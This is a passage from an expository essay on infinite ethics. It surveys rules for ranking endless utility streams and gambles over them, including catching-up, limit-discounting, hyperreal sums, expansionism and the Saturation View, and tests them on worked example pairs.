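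Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, used a probability argument. In the version with two values, a fair coin toss sets the value of each period in the streams x and y, and we ask how likely x is to be better than y. Swapping finitely many periods doesn't change which stream is better, so the Hewitt–Savage law implies that "x is better" has probability 0 or 1, if it has a probability at all. Both streams are generated in the same way, so "y is better" must have the same probability. They can't both have probability 1, so both have probability 0, and x and y are equally good with probability 1.

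Some stream is then exactly as good as almost every other stream, so the streams that match it in value form a set of probability 1. If we reverse the first coin toss in each of these, the reversed streams also form a set of probability 1. But under Pareto, reversing a toss makes a stream better or worse, so none of the reversed streams still match. The two sets therefore have no streams in common, which is impossible if each has probability 1. It follows that "x is at least as good as y" has no probability, which means that the ranking is a non-measurable set.

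Non-measurable sets need the Axiom of Choice, or something like it. In 1970 Robert Solovay described a mathematical universe in which every set of real numbers is measurable. It satisfies the usual axioms of set theory, but with a weaker axiom, dependent choice, in place of the Axiom of Choice. Dependent choice allows an endless sequence of choices, each of which can depend on the one before, and Zame notes that it is enough for nearly all of formal economics. In Solovay's universe no complete ranking with Pareto and finite anonymity exists. Zame also proved that, even with the full Axiom of Choice, nobody can write a formula and prove from the standard axioms that it defines such a ranking. Some formula may define one, but we could not prove from those axioms that it does.

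*Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers 2009) has a proof that is closer to the futures at issue here. Two streams trade places at each date in an endless schedule. One stream is at 1 from the first date until the second, from the third until the fourth, and so on, and the other is at 1 in between. The schedule 1, 2, 4, 8, … gives the test pair with doubling blocks.

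A complete ranking must rank the two streams for every schedule. Suppose it ranks the second stream higher. If we delete the first date, the streams exchange roles, except that the old first stream also loses its opening run of 1s. The old second stream must still be better, but it now comes first, so the ranking is reversed. Lauwers gets a reversal in the remaining cases by deleting other dates. The dates in any schedule can therefore be used to form schedules with opposite rankings. This means that the schedules whose second stream ranks higher form what mathematicians call a non-Ramsey collection, and the existence of such a collection can't be proved from the usual axioms of set theory with only dependent choice.

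The proof uses only rankings of pairs of this kind. So a rule that respects both principles and doesn't need the Axiom of Choice must fail to rank some pair of futures that alternate between good and bad ages, however many other pairs it ranks. Lauwers's proof also works with a weaker form of Pareto, in which an improvement counts only when it reaches infinitely many periods.

This is close to useless for someone who has to use a ranking. Lauwers borrows the mathematician Hermann Weyl's comparison of such a proof to an announcement that a treasure exists, with no word of where it is, and adds that in this case nobody will ever find out. The question of which of two unranked streams is better "under Svensson's ranking" has no answer, because there are many such rankings and we can't fully specify any of them. A planner can still stipulate verdicts for a shortlist, and as long as these don't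 conflict with catching-up or with one another, some complete ranking agrees with them all. But the verdicts then rest entirely on the planner's judgement, and the existence of that ranking adds no support to them.

### Almost all pairs, or almost none

Zame also wrongly claimed that any strict ranking that treats periods alike, even a non-constructive one, must fail to order almost all pairs of randomly drawn streams. Michael Greinecker and Michael Nielsen found a counterexample in 2025. Their counterexample is the complete ranking from *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* mentioned earlier.

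The construction changes Svensson's only slightly. It puts streams into the same group if they are finite rearrangements of each other, and ranks one group above another if some member of the first beats some member of the second by Pareto. It then extends this ranking to a complete order in which no two groups tie, so a stream ties only with its own finite rearrangements. There are only countably many of these, and a randomly drawn y has probability zero of being any particular one, so the probability of a tie is zero.

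Greinecker and Nielsen's correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* traces the mistake to one step. Zame showed that the pairs in which x is better contain no measurable set with positive probability, and likewise for the pairs in which y is better. He concluded that the two collections together contain none either. That follows if the collections are measurable, but it can fail if they are not, and in the counterexample the two collections together have probability 1. Zame's other theorems still hold because their proofs already assume measurability in order to refute it.

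The two results are compatible if we distinguish rules that people can write down from rules that merely exist. As we saw with the random walks, the measurable rules of overtaking and catching-up order almost none of these pairs. Zame's original argument extends this to every measurable rule that treats periods alike, whether or not it uses running totals. A ranking that strictly orders almost all of the pairs must be non-measurable, and nobody can apply it. However, few people would model a civilisation as a series of independent random draws, and we can't infer from the result how many realistic pairs an explicit rule leaves unranked.

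### Does no utility mean no guidance?

An impartial ranking can still compare some endless futures even if no utility covers all of them. Koopmans came close to treating the lack of such a utility as the end of the attempt. In a passage that Lauwers quotes, he admitted an ethical preference for neutrality between generations, but reported that no utility function combines neutrality with certain other reasonable postulates. He then defended discounting. His own theorem shows how restrictive those postulates are, because continuity and four other conditions together leave discounted sums as the only possible rankings. Insisting on a well-behaved utility therefore already takes a side on whether later people should count for less, and Lauwers concludes that a partial ranking is the more neutral starting point.

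The inference is also logically invalid. No utility function represents the dictionary order, yet it ranks every pair of options. None represents overtaking either, but overtaking still ranks permanent mediocre rule against extinction whenever the two levels differ. Basu and Mitra's theorem leaves these rankings intact and shows only that no assignment of real numbers reproduces them for all streams at once.

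The proof relies on ranking all streams at once, because it requires uncountably many of them, and nobody chooses from a menu of that size. Even the futures that could be described in a finite text, in any given language, can be put in a list, so they form a countable set. Gorno and Monteiro prove that a transitive ranking of a countable set of options always has a utility. To see why, we can place the options on the number line one at a time. Each new option goes above those it beats, below those that beat it, and level with any that are equally good. Only finitely many numbers are already in use, so there is always room. If we do this with catching-up, an option with the highest number is maximal, meaning that no other available option beats it.

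When the catching-up criterion leaves two streams unranked, such a utility may give either one the higher number, depending on the order in which we placed them, and that order has no ethical significance. The sizes of the differences between its numbers are also meaningless, unlike those on the cardinal scales that exist within families of streams.

Dubey and colleagues observe that without a utility on the whole set of streams, economists can't use their standard methods for finding the best policy under constraints. They add that policy-making could rely on pairwise comparisons alone, provided that someone can state the rule for making them. Overtaking and catching-up meet that condition for every pair they rank.

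## Rules that rank more pairs, and what they cost

Overtaking and catching-up compare only running totals. Other rules are designed to rank more pairs of streams. No explicit rule can satisfy both Pareto and finite anonymity and still rank every pair, so each of these rules must leave some pairs unranked or give up one of those principles. We can test them on three pairs from earlier. The alternating pair compares (1, 0, 1, 0, …) with (0, 1, 0, 1, …). The 1,0,0,1 pair compares (1, 0, 0, 1) repeated with (0, 1, 1, 0) repeated. In the doubling pair, the 1s alternate between the two streams in blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

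### Letting the discount vanish

Limit-discounted utilitarianism, which Jonsson and Voorneveld proposed, uses discounting only as scaffolding. Choose a discount factor δ slightly below 1, multiply the difference between the streams in period t by δᵗ⁻¹, add everything up, and call the result S(δ). Then let δ rise towards 1, so that the bias towards early periods disappears:

x is at least as good as y if and only if lim inf S(δ) ≥ 0 as δ → 1.

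For the alternating pair, S(δ) = 1 − δ + δ² − δ³ + …, which equals 1/(1 + δ) and approaches 1/2 as δ approaches 1, so the first stream is better by 1/2. For the 1,0,0,1 pair, S(δ) = (1 − δ)/(1 + δ²). At any fixed δ the first stream is slightly ahead because its good period comes first, but this lead approaches 0 as δ approaches 1, so the streams are equally good. Any bonus breaks this tie, whereas under catching-up a bonus had to be at least 1 to rank the pair.

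The doubling pair defeats the rule. After the first period, the contest repeats its own past at half speed with the roles reversed, which gives

S(δ) = 1 − (δ + δ²) S(δ²).

Squaring δ roughly doubles the discount rate, and δ + δ² is close to 2. So each time we halve the discount rate, the other future takes the lead, and the lead nearly doubles.

| Discount rate per period | Lead of the first stream, S(δ) |
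|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.36 |
| 0.25% | −1.71 |
| 0.125% | 4.41 |
| 0.063% | −7.81 |
| 0.031% | 16.6 |
| 0.016% | −32.2 |

These swings keep growing, so the pair stays unranked whatever finite bonus we add. But if the blocks lengthen more slowly, with lengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, S(δ) converges to 1/4 and the first stream is better, even though the swings in D(t) still outgrow any finite bonus.

Small swings don't guarantee a ranking either. Jonsson and Voorneveld give a stream whose running total is 0 from period k! to period 2k! − 1, for every k, and 1 at all other times. Its discounted sum keeps moving between 3/4 and 1, so the rule cannot rank the stream against a single benefit of 0.9. The rule still does better than catching-up, which cannot rank the stream against any single benefit strictly between 0 and 1.

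Jonsson and Voorneveld's compensation principle explains why the alternating pair should differ by exactly 1/2. It holds that delaying a stream by one period does no harm if the new opening period is worth the stream's long-run average. The second stream is the first one delayed by a period, but it opens with 0 and the average is 1/2, so it is worse by 1/2. To support the principle, they suppose that (c, u) is exactly as good as u = (a, b, a, b, …). Putting the same c in front of both shouldn't affect the comparison, so (c, c, u) is as good as (c, u), and therefore as good as u. But (c, c, u) and u differ only in their first two periods, which are c and c in one and a and b in the other. They can be equally good only if 2c = a + b, which makes c the long-run average of u.

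A similar argument counts against calling the alternating pair equal, as some critics would. If u = (1, 0, 1, 0, …) were as good as (0, u), then (0, u) would be as good as (0, 0, u), and so u would be as good as (0, 0, u). But these two differ only in the first period, where u has a 1 and (0, 0, u) has a 0, so Pareto ranks u higher. Leaving the pair unranked, as Asheim and colleagues preferred, avoids this contradiction.

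Limit-discounting ranks some streams as equal when catching-up ranks one above the other. For example, suppose a stream is worth 1 in periods 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on and 0 otherwise, and a second stream is the same but delayed by one period. The original is never behind and is ahead by 1 infinitely often, so catching-up ranks it higher. But its long-run average is zero, so limit-discounting ranks the two equally. Limit-discounting also depends on the order of the periods. After Asheim and colleagues' rearrangement of the alternating pair, the stream that was worse by 1/2 becomes better by 3/2.

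### Where vanishing discounts rank everything

Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, found a setting without these gaps. In a Markov decision process, a system is in some state at each step and an agent picks an action. The state and action together determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Jonsson proves that limit-discounting ranks every pair of expected-reward streams if there are finitely many states and actions and the agent follows stationary policies, which choose the action from the current state alone.

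In this setting, a stationary policy produces a stream made up of a repeating pattern plus a remainder with a finite sum. If two of these streams have different long-run averages, the one with the higher average is better. If the averages match, the running difference between their totals settles into a repeating pattern, and the sign of that difference's average determines which stream is better. Jonsson also shows that if a rule satisfies Pareto, finite anonymity and three other conditions that overtaking-style rules share, any stationary policy it picks out as best is also best by the average of the running difference.

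The theorem applies only to stationary policies, a restriction that is easy to overlook. It rules out a finite system whose good and bad ages keep getting longer under a fixed policy. A civilisation that changes its policy with the date, or that can pass through infinitely many states, may still produce unranked futures. For example, someone who can pick 1 or 0 in each period can produce both streams of the doubling pair by choosing according to the date. A popular summary, *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, describes the result too broadly, as covering any endless sequence of choices from finitely many options.

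### Long-run averages

The averaging rule ranks streams by their long-run average, which is the value that the average up to period t approaches as t grows. Both streams in the alternating pair average 1/2, as do both in the 1,0,0,1 pair, so each pair ties. Neither stream in the doubling pair has a long-run average, so the rule cannot rank them.

A bonus of b in one period raises the average up to period t by only b/t, which shrinks to zero as t grows, so averaging gives no weight to one-off benefits. Jonsson compares starting the stream (2, 0, 2, 0, …) now with receiving c now and starting the stream one period later. Limit-discounting ranks waiting higher if c is above 1, while averaging ranks the two options equally however large c is. Averaging does even worse with futures that end. If empty periods count as zero, all such futures average zero, so a billion flourishing years followed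 by extinction rank equally with extinction tomorrow and with a billion years of torture followed by extinction.

Nakamura traces this behaviour to a few axioms that only the long-run average satisfies. The ranking must be continuous, finitely anonymous, and complete for bounded streams that have averages. It must rank stream x above stream y if x is higher in every period by at least some fixed margin. Adding the same amount to the same period of both streams must not change their order. Finally, suppose we replace everything after period T in each stream with that stream's average up to T. If x is at least as good as y after this replacement for all large T, then the original x must be at least as good as the original y.

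To see why, suppose x has the higher average. For large T, x's average over the first T periods exceeds y's by some amount g. Anonymity and the condition about adding the same amount to one period imply that moving value from one period to another leaves a stream equally good. So we can move value among y's first T periods until each is exactly g below the same period in x. With the tails replaced by averages, x is then higher by g in every period and therefore better, and the last axiom extends this ranking to the original streams.

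Continuity makes one-off benefits worthless. Suppose y is x plus a single bonus of 100. x with a permanent gain of 0.001 per period has a higher average than y, and so is better. The same holds for every smaller positive gain, so as the gain approaches zero, continuity requires x itself to be at least as good as y.

By weakening Pareto this far, Nakamura gets explicit rankings of all bounded streams, each represented by a utility function. The cautious rule scores a stream, roughly, by the lowest level its running average keeps returning to, and the hopeful rule by the highest. Both streams of the doubling pair score 1/3 under the cautious rule and 2/3 under the hopeful rule, so they tie under each. The cautious rule ranks a future that stays at 1/2 forever above either stream, and the hopeful rule ranks it below. Two further rules use discounted averages as the discount rate approaches zero.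 They also disagree about the steady future, because one scores the streams at about 0.497 and the other at about 0.503. Nakamura's axioms don't determine which rule to use. If we also require the score to be fully additive, it can lie anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3 for these streams, and Nakamura's proof that such scores exist relies on the Axiom of Choice.

Averaging does little to help rank the pairs that overtaking leaves unranked. Overtaking already ranks any two streams whose long-run averages differ, so averaging adds only ties between streams that have averages. Many of those ties replace good strict rankings from overtaking.

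### Hyperreal totals and ultrafilters

Ordinary sums miss some infinite differences between streams and averages miss finite ones, so Ord uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities. Each hyperreal comes from an endless sequence of ordinary numbers, and Ord values a stream at the hyperreal that comes from its running totals. The stream (1, 1, 1, …) has an infinite value, which Ord calls ω, so (2, 2, 2, …) is worth 2ω and (0, 1, 1, …) is worth ω − 1.

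Comparing two such numbers is easy if one sequence stays ahead. If the lead keeps switching, we need a rule for which dates count. An ultrafilter provides one by classifying every set of dates as large or small. Any set containing all but finitely many dates is large. Any set that contains a large set is also large, and so is the overlap of two large sets. For any set of dates, either that set or the set of all remaining dates is large, but not both. One number is greater than another if its sequence is ahead on a large set of dates.

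In the alternating pair, the first stream is ahead by 1 on odd dates and level on even dates. If the odd dates form a large set, the first stream is better by 1. If the even dates do, the streams are equal. In the 1,0,0,1 pair, the first stream is 1 ahead, 1 behind or level, depending on the ultrafilter. The range is far wider for the doubling pair. The first stream is better by (ω + 2)/3 if the dates on which its blocks end form a large set, and worse by ω/3 if the dates on which the second stream's blocks end do.

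Ord prefers to accept only the verdicts that are true on all ultrafilters, and these are exactly the verdicts of strict overtaking. If D(t) is above zero from some period on, the first stream leads on all but finitely many dates, and such a set of dates is large under every ultrafilter. If D(t) is zero or below at infinitely many dates, those dates form a large set under some ultrafilter, so the strict verdict is not true on all of them. The alternating pair therefore gets no strict verdict under this rule, although the first stream is never worse.

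Committing to a single ultrafilter would rank every pair, but it would be another non-constructive ranking that nobody can specify. Ord suggests averaging over ultrafilters as a compromise, an attractive idea, but has not found a satisfactory way to define the average. Intuitively, half of the ultrafilters should favour the odd dates and half the even ones, so the alternating pair would differ by 1/2, as under limit-discounting. For 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, the same idea gives 1/4, which is also the limit of its discounted sums.

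Hyperreals add a measure of how much futures differ in value. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a civilisation could live forever on finite energy by hibernating for exponentially longer stretches between active periods of fixed length. Ord puts the value of such a future at around the logarithm of ω, compared with ω for constant flourishing. Overtaking also ranks it lower, but doesn't measure by how much.

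### Regions of spacetime, or persons?

So far, value has been attached to periods, which come in order. A world that is also infinite in space has no such obvious order. Hayden Wilkinson and other philosophers have proposed a natural extension called expansionism, which adds up the value inside a region of spacetime as the region grows. In a strict version, one world is better than another if its total is always higher once the region passes a certain size. For streams that begin at period 1 and unfold in one place, this is the same as overtaking, so the three test pairs stay unranked.

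In space the method needs a centre, and the choice of centre can change the ranking. Suppose an endless line has a planet at every whole-number position except 0, and each planet is worth 1 if it is to the right of 0 and −1 if it is to the left. A region centred on 0 always has a total of 0. A large enough region centred on 5 always has a total of 10, and one centred on −5 has a total of −10. So the method ranks this world as equal to, better than or worse than an empty one, depending on the centre, and Ord accepts that physical space has no privileged centre.

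Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, adds that expansionism ranks worlds without measuring how much better one is than another, and that it is too sensitive to where things are. Suppose an infinite line of identical good planets is packed one part in a million more tightly, and a billion terrible planets are added, each as bad as a good one is good. Nobody on the original planets is better off. But a region reaching r spacings in each direction now contains about 2r/1,000,000 extra good planets, which outnumber the terrible ones once r passes 500 trillion. Expansionism therefore ranks the new world higher.

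Examples like this push people towards treating persons as the locations of value. Moving a planet changes nobody's life, so it shouldn't change the value of the world. The two views can conflict directly, as in puzzles that James Cain raised in 1995. In a simple version, there are infinitely many people, who all live forever.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
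| Person 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | … |
| Person 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | … |
| Person 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | … |
| Person 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | … |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |

This world is worse for everyone than one in which the same people stay at 0 forever, because each person (row) is happy for a finite time and then miserable forever. But it is better at every time, because in each period (column) infinitely many people are happy and only finitely many are miserable.

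The result depends on the shape of the growing regions, so using them doesn't settle the matter. The first N people over the first N periods have a total of −N. Twice as many people over the same periods have a total of N² − N, while the same people over twice as many periods have a total of −N² − N. An expansionist would have to justify a rate of exchange between space and time.

In this case, comparing the worlds person by person seems better, because it is hard to believe that one world is better than another if everyone in it would rightly prefer the other. But persons are poor locations for comparing most long-run futures, because different courses of history contain different people, who can't be matched one by one. People also have no natural order, so there is no running total to follow, and Ord admits he does not see how hyperreal sums could apply to an unordered set of persons.

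### The most that label-blind rules can rank

If a rule ignores people's order and names, there is a limit to what it can rank. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* assumes Pareto, permutation invariance, and that mixing both worlds with the same third world, person by person and in the same proportion, never reverses or removes a verdict. When each world contains only finitely many different welfare levels, one ranking that meets these conditions includes every comparison made by any other that meets them. It adds up the gains and losses between two worlds, and ranks them only if the answer is the same whatever order we add them in.

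With finitely many welfare levels, this leaves a pair unranked exactly when infinitely many people gain and infinitely many lose. All three test pairs are like this once we ignore the order of the periods, so label-blind rules cannot rank any of them.

This is because an infinite group can be split into any number of infinite groups. Suppose infinitely many people gain 1, everyone else loses 1, and the result is at least as good as before. The mixing condition lets us replace the starting point with a world where everyone is at 0, and the gains and losses with 1/2. Split the losers into two infinite groups, then relabel people so that each of the three groups in turn is the one that gains. All three versions must be at least as good as the zero world, and so must their equal mixture. But in the mixture everyone gains 1/2 a third of the time and loses 1/2 the rest, for a net loss of 1/6, so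 by Pareto it is worse than the zero world, which is a contradiction. The same argument with gains and losses swapped rules out the opposite verdict.

A serious drawback of label-blind rules is that they leave some pairs unranked even when one world looks far better. Suppose that 99 of every hundred people in the first world are happy and one is miserable, and that in the second world the same people swap, so the happy are miserable and the miserable are happy. The first world looks far better, but the pair is unranked because the proportion of 99 to 1 depends on how we group the people. Ord considers it a strength of hyperreal sums that they can rank such a pair, but they can do so only because they use an order that label-blind rules exclude.

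The label-blind ranking can still compare some futures. In the earlier example of a thousand worse periods followed by a permanent gain of 0.01, it agrees with overtaking because only finitely many periods lose. The theorem also does not rule out some comparisons that fall outside its assumptions. If infinitely many people gain 1 each while others lose 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a rule can rank this as an improvement without breaking any of the three conditions, even though the losses add up to infinity.

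### Bounded value and the Saturation View

The Saturation View redefines a world's value so that even endless worlds get a finite score. MacAskill's motive is to account for the value of variety. If digital minds can be copied with few resources, most theories of value imply that we should fill the future with copies of whichever mind yields the most welfare per unit of resources. Forethought considers this a serious defect in those theories and proposes that each extra copy of an experience should add less value than the last.

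The view starts from a space of possible kinds of experience. Each experience lends intensity, in proportion to its welfare, to its own kind s and to very similar kinds. Let I⁺(s) be the total positive intensity at s, and I⁻(s) the total negative intensity. The value of a world is

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) ds − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) ds.

The function φ rises from 0 towards 1, ever more slowly, and C(s) is the most value available at kind s. MacAskill assumes that C has a finite total over all kinds, so V cannot go above that total or below its negative, however many experiences there are. If the intensity at some kind becomes infinite, φ reaches 1.

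Forethought's toy version has nine cells. A cell with intensity x contributes φ(x) = x/(x + 1) to the world's value, so each can contribute at most 1. Copies of one kind of experience spread their welfare equally over up to six neighbouring cells. If their total welfare is 6, each of the six cells has intensity 1, and the world is worth 3. With a total of 18 it is worth 4.5, and with 600 about 5.94. Even infinitely many copies can't raise its value above 6, whereas a varied world can approach 9.

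How this view ranks the test pairs depends on what the good periods contain. If each good period holds the same kind of experience and the other periods are empty, both streams in every pair contain infinitely many copies of that experience, so they tie. But (1, 1, 1, …) also ties with (1, 0, 1, 0, …), so the view violates Pareto here. MacAskill leans towards restoring such differences by using hyperreal intensities as tie-breakers and accepting only rankings that hold under every ultrafilter. For these pairs, that brings back the gaps in overtaking, but only among worlds with equal main scores.

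Two endless mixtures of good and bad can also get the same main score, even if one has 99 good periods for each terrible one and the other has the proportions reversed. This happens when the good periods are all alike and the terrible ones are too, because both kinds of experience then saturate in both futures. For anyone worried about lasting misery, that seems worse than leaving a hard case unranked. A future that kept producing new kinds of good experience would score higher, but only until it ran out of new kinds worth having.

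The view also violates separability, the principle that whatever two options have in common should not affect their ranking. Every comparison by running difference relies on this principle, because it cancels the values that the options share. Suppose we can add 1 unit of intensity to one region of the toy world or 1/2 unit to a separate region. If both regions start with an intensity of 0, the first option adds 1/2 in value and the second adds 1/3. But if the first region already has an intensity of 1, because similar lives were lived there long ago, the first option adds only 1/6, and the second becomes better.

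MacAskill defends this as simply what valuing variety involves, and argues that it would rarely matter. If each experience affects only a tiny part of the space, and φ is nearly linear until there are enormous numbers of near-copies, ordinary comparisons come out almost exactly as if we had added up welfare. This reply is good for small worlds but much weaker for endless ones, where the results depend entirely on the bend in φ. MacAskill concedes that, without the hyperreal tie-breaker, nothing anyone did could improve a fully saturated world, and that we may well live in one.

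Suffering raises the hardest problem. In the toy version, adding a million units of suffering to a cell that already has a negative intensity of 999,999 lowers the world's score by only 0.0000005. A pleasure of 0.000001 in a dark cell more than makes up for that loss. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against the view. Letting suffering add up without limit would remove the problem, but an endlessly miserable future would then have no finite score, and the view would lose the comparisons that the cap was meant to secure.

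### The verdicts side by side

The Saturation View's row assumes that all good periods contain the same kind of experience and leaves out the hyperreal tie-breaker.

| Rule | Alternating pair | 1,0,0,1 pair | Doubling pair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching-up, for comparison | First better | Unranked | Unranked | Leaves many gaps |
| Limit-discounting | First better by 1/2 | Equal | Unranked | Turns some strict rankings into ties |
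| Long-run average | Equal | Equal | Unranked | Ignores one-off benefits |
| Nakamura's explicit complete rules | Equal | Equal | Equal | Also ignore one-off benefits, and disagree about steady futures |
| Hyperreals, all ultrafilters | Unranked, but first never worse | Unranked | Unranked | Ranks no more than overtaking |
| Hyperreals, one ultrafilter | First better or equal | Depends on the ultrafilter | Depends on the ultrafilter | Nobody can specify the ultrafilter |
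| Expanding regions, strict form | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | Depends on centre, shape and spacing |
| Largest label-blind ranking | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | Ignores proportions of gainers and losers |
| Saturation View | Equal | Equal | Equal | Drops separability, and extra copies stop counting |

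## Comparing gambles over endless futures

All the rules so far compare streams that are certain to happen, but nobody faces a choice between two certain streams. A government that requires safety tests for AI systems makes some futures more likely and others less likely. Its options are prospects (probability distributions over outcomes), and a ranking of outcomes is often not enough to compare prospects.

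Suppose outcome A is better than B, and B is better than C. This order is enough to show that a 51 per cent chance of A, with C otherwise, is better than a 50 per cent chance. But it does not show whether a coin toss between A and C is better than getting B for certain. That depends on whether A is better than B by more than B is better than C.

The usual way to compare gambles is by expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. This fails if the totals are infinite, because half of an infinite total is as large as the whole. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, warned that theories which add up value lead to paralysis in an infinite world, since they seem to imply that nothing anyone does matters.

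When all the streams belong to one family, we can rank gambles over them by expected value on the cardinal scale described earlier. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation and risk*, compares a coin toss between (2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, …) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, …) with the certainty of (1, 1, 1, …). The second stream is the worst of the three. If we set its value at 0, the first stream has a value of 5 and the certain stream a value of 2. The toss has an expected value of 2.5, so it is better than the certain stream. Prospects whose outcomes differ by infinite amounts are harder to compare.

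### Adding up differences in any order

Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, start from two principles that they find in almost every proposal for extending total value to infinite worlds. Both principles attach value to locations, which can be periods, people or regions of spacetime, and both count a location that does not exist as zero. Write Vₓ(l) for the value at location l in outcome x. The Sum of Differences principle is then:

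x is better than y if Σₗ (Vₓ(l) − Vᵧ(l)) > 0.

If the differences sum to zero, the outcomes are equally good. The sum must be the same in whatever order we add the terms, or go to plus infinity in every order. Subtracting (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …) from (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, …) gives −1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. These differences add up to 1 in any order, so (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, …) is better.

The order of the gains and losses can change the answer only if both have infinite totals. For example, with infinitely many gains of 1 and infinitely many losses of 1, taking two gains for each loss gives a total of plus infinity, while taking two losses for each gain gives minus infinity. The principle therefore has the same gaps as the largest label-blind ranking from the previous section, which uses the same sum.

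The Sum of Value-Probability Differences extends this idea to prospects P and Q:

P is better than Q if Σ₍ᵥ,ₗ₎ v × [P(V(l) = v) − Q(V(l) = v)] > 0.

Here P(V(l) = v) is the probability, under P, that location l has value v. For each location and each possible value, we multiply the value by the difference in its probability between the two prospects. Then we add up these products, and again the order must not matter. Tarsney and Wilkinson illustrate this with the following pair.

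| Prospect | Probability | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Location 4 | Location 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| P | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| Q | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Q | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |

From location 4 onwards, P and Q both give every location an even chance of 1 or 0, so those terms cancel. Over the first three locations, P's expected total is 3 and Q's is 2, so P is better. The later terms cancel even if the choice changes what happens at every later location. For example, location 4 might get 1 under P if a coin lands heads, and under Q if the same coin lands tails, but its chance of getting 1 is the same under both.

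If a choice changes the chances at only finitely many locations, we can calculate as if those locations were all that existed. Tarsney and Wilkinson think many everyday choices, such as what to eat for breakfast, are like this. Choices that affect humanity's survival or its lasting institutions may change the chances at infinitely many locations, depending on what physics allows.

The order of addition can matter even if every possible future is finite. In the Pasadena game, devised by the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the player gains 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, and we can make these terms add up to any total by reordering them. The game therefore has no expected value, and neither does any option that includes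 even a small chance of playing it.

Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence about the far future supports a distribution with the same defect. In the underlying model, isolated clusters of civilisation multiply and die off at random, and life in them may be good or bad on average. If Wilkinson's argument is right, assuming that every future has a finite total doesn't restore ordinary expected values. Wilkinson shows that a strong enough extension of expected value theory can still evaluate such a distribution.

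### Shifts in probability

In the simplest infinite case that Tarsney and Wilkinson consider, an endless population may come to exist, and every life in it would be worth 1. One option gives this population a 50 per cent chance of existing and the other gives it 51 per cent. The second option is better because its expected value is 0.01 higher at every location, so the sum of the differences goes to plus infinity in any order. Ord's method, which uses hyperreal values, also separates the options, valuing them at 0.5ω and 0.51ω, whereas in the standard theory both expected values are infinite.

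In a second case, the population has a 10 per cent chance of existing under both gambles. Under Q, there is a 5 per cent chance that everyone has a life worth 2 and a 5 per cent chance that everyone has a life worth 1. Under P, these chances are 5.1 and 4.9 per cent. P is clearly better, but the principle does not rank the two. Moving from Q to P adds 0.002 in expected value at each location from lives worth 2 and subtracts 0.001 from lives worth 1, so over infinitely many locations the gains and the losses are both infinite.

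The remedy is to measure values from a baseline b(l) at each location:

P is better than Q if, for some baseline b, Σ₍ᵥ,ₗ₎ (v − b(l)) × [P(V(l) = v) − Q(V(l) = v)] > 0.

With a baseline of 1 everywhere, each location contributes 0.001 from the lives worth 2 and nothing from the lives worth 1. The sum then goes to plus infinity in any order, so P is better. The choice of baseline can remove the dependence on order, but it cannot reverse a ranking. At each location the probabilities add up to 1 under both prospects, so the differences in probability add up to zero. Subtracting the same number from every value therefore leaves the location's total unchanged, at 0.001 in this case.

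Even with a baseline, three of Tarsney and Wilkinson's cases remain unranked:

- **Mixed lives.** An endless population would contain lives worth 1 and lives worth −1 in alternation, and one option raises its chance of existing from 50 to 51 per cent. Half the locations gain 0.01 and the other half lose 0.01.
- **Different people.** An endless population has a 50 per cent chance of existing either way, but the choice determines who will be in it. One option gives values of 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on to people 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The other gives the same values to people 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on.
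- **Different norms.** An endless population will live under norms that produce either (2, 6, 2, 6, …) or (3, 4, 3, 4, …). One option raises the chance of the first from 50 to 51 per cent, so the odd locations lose 0.01 and the even ones gain 0.02.

In each case, infinitely many locations gain and infinitely many lose, by amounts that don't shrink, so no baseline helps to compare the options. Tarsney and Wilkinson find no intuitively clear answer in any of these cases and think the options may be incomparable.

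The principle that any rearrangement of values leaves a world equally good contradicts Pareto, so anyone who accepts Pareto needs a different reason to call the options equally good when they differ only in who will exist. Another response is to treat positions in space and time, rather than people, as the locations of value. In *Infinite aggregation*, Wilkinson (2020) argues that views which put people first face serious problems, including incomparability. If positions are the locations, and both populations would fill the same positions with the same values, the two options do not differ at all.

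The choice of locations can also matter for the mixed population of humans with good lives and animals with bad ones. If every location is necessarily human or necessarily non-human, making this population more likely brings infinite gains for the humans and infinite losses for the animals. But if a location could hold a human in one possible future and an animal in another, each location might face much the same chances, and making the population more likely might affect them all in the same way.

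### What time order adds

Overtaking and catching-up add values in one fixed order, so they can rank some pairs that the order-independent principles cannot. The simplest way to apply them to two prospects is to calculate each prospect's expected value in every period and track the difference between the two running totals. The results for the three unranked cases depend on when the lives occur.

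| Case | Running difference, one life per period | Running difference, two lives per period |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed lives, made more likely | 0.01, 0, 0.01, 0, … | 0, 0, 0, 0, … |
| Different people, first option against second | 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0, … | 0, 0, 0, 0, … |
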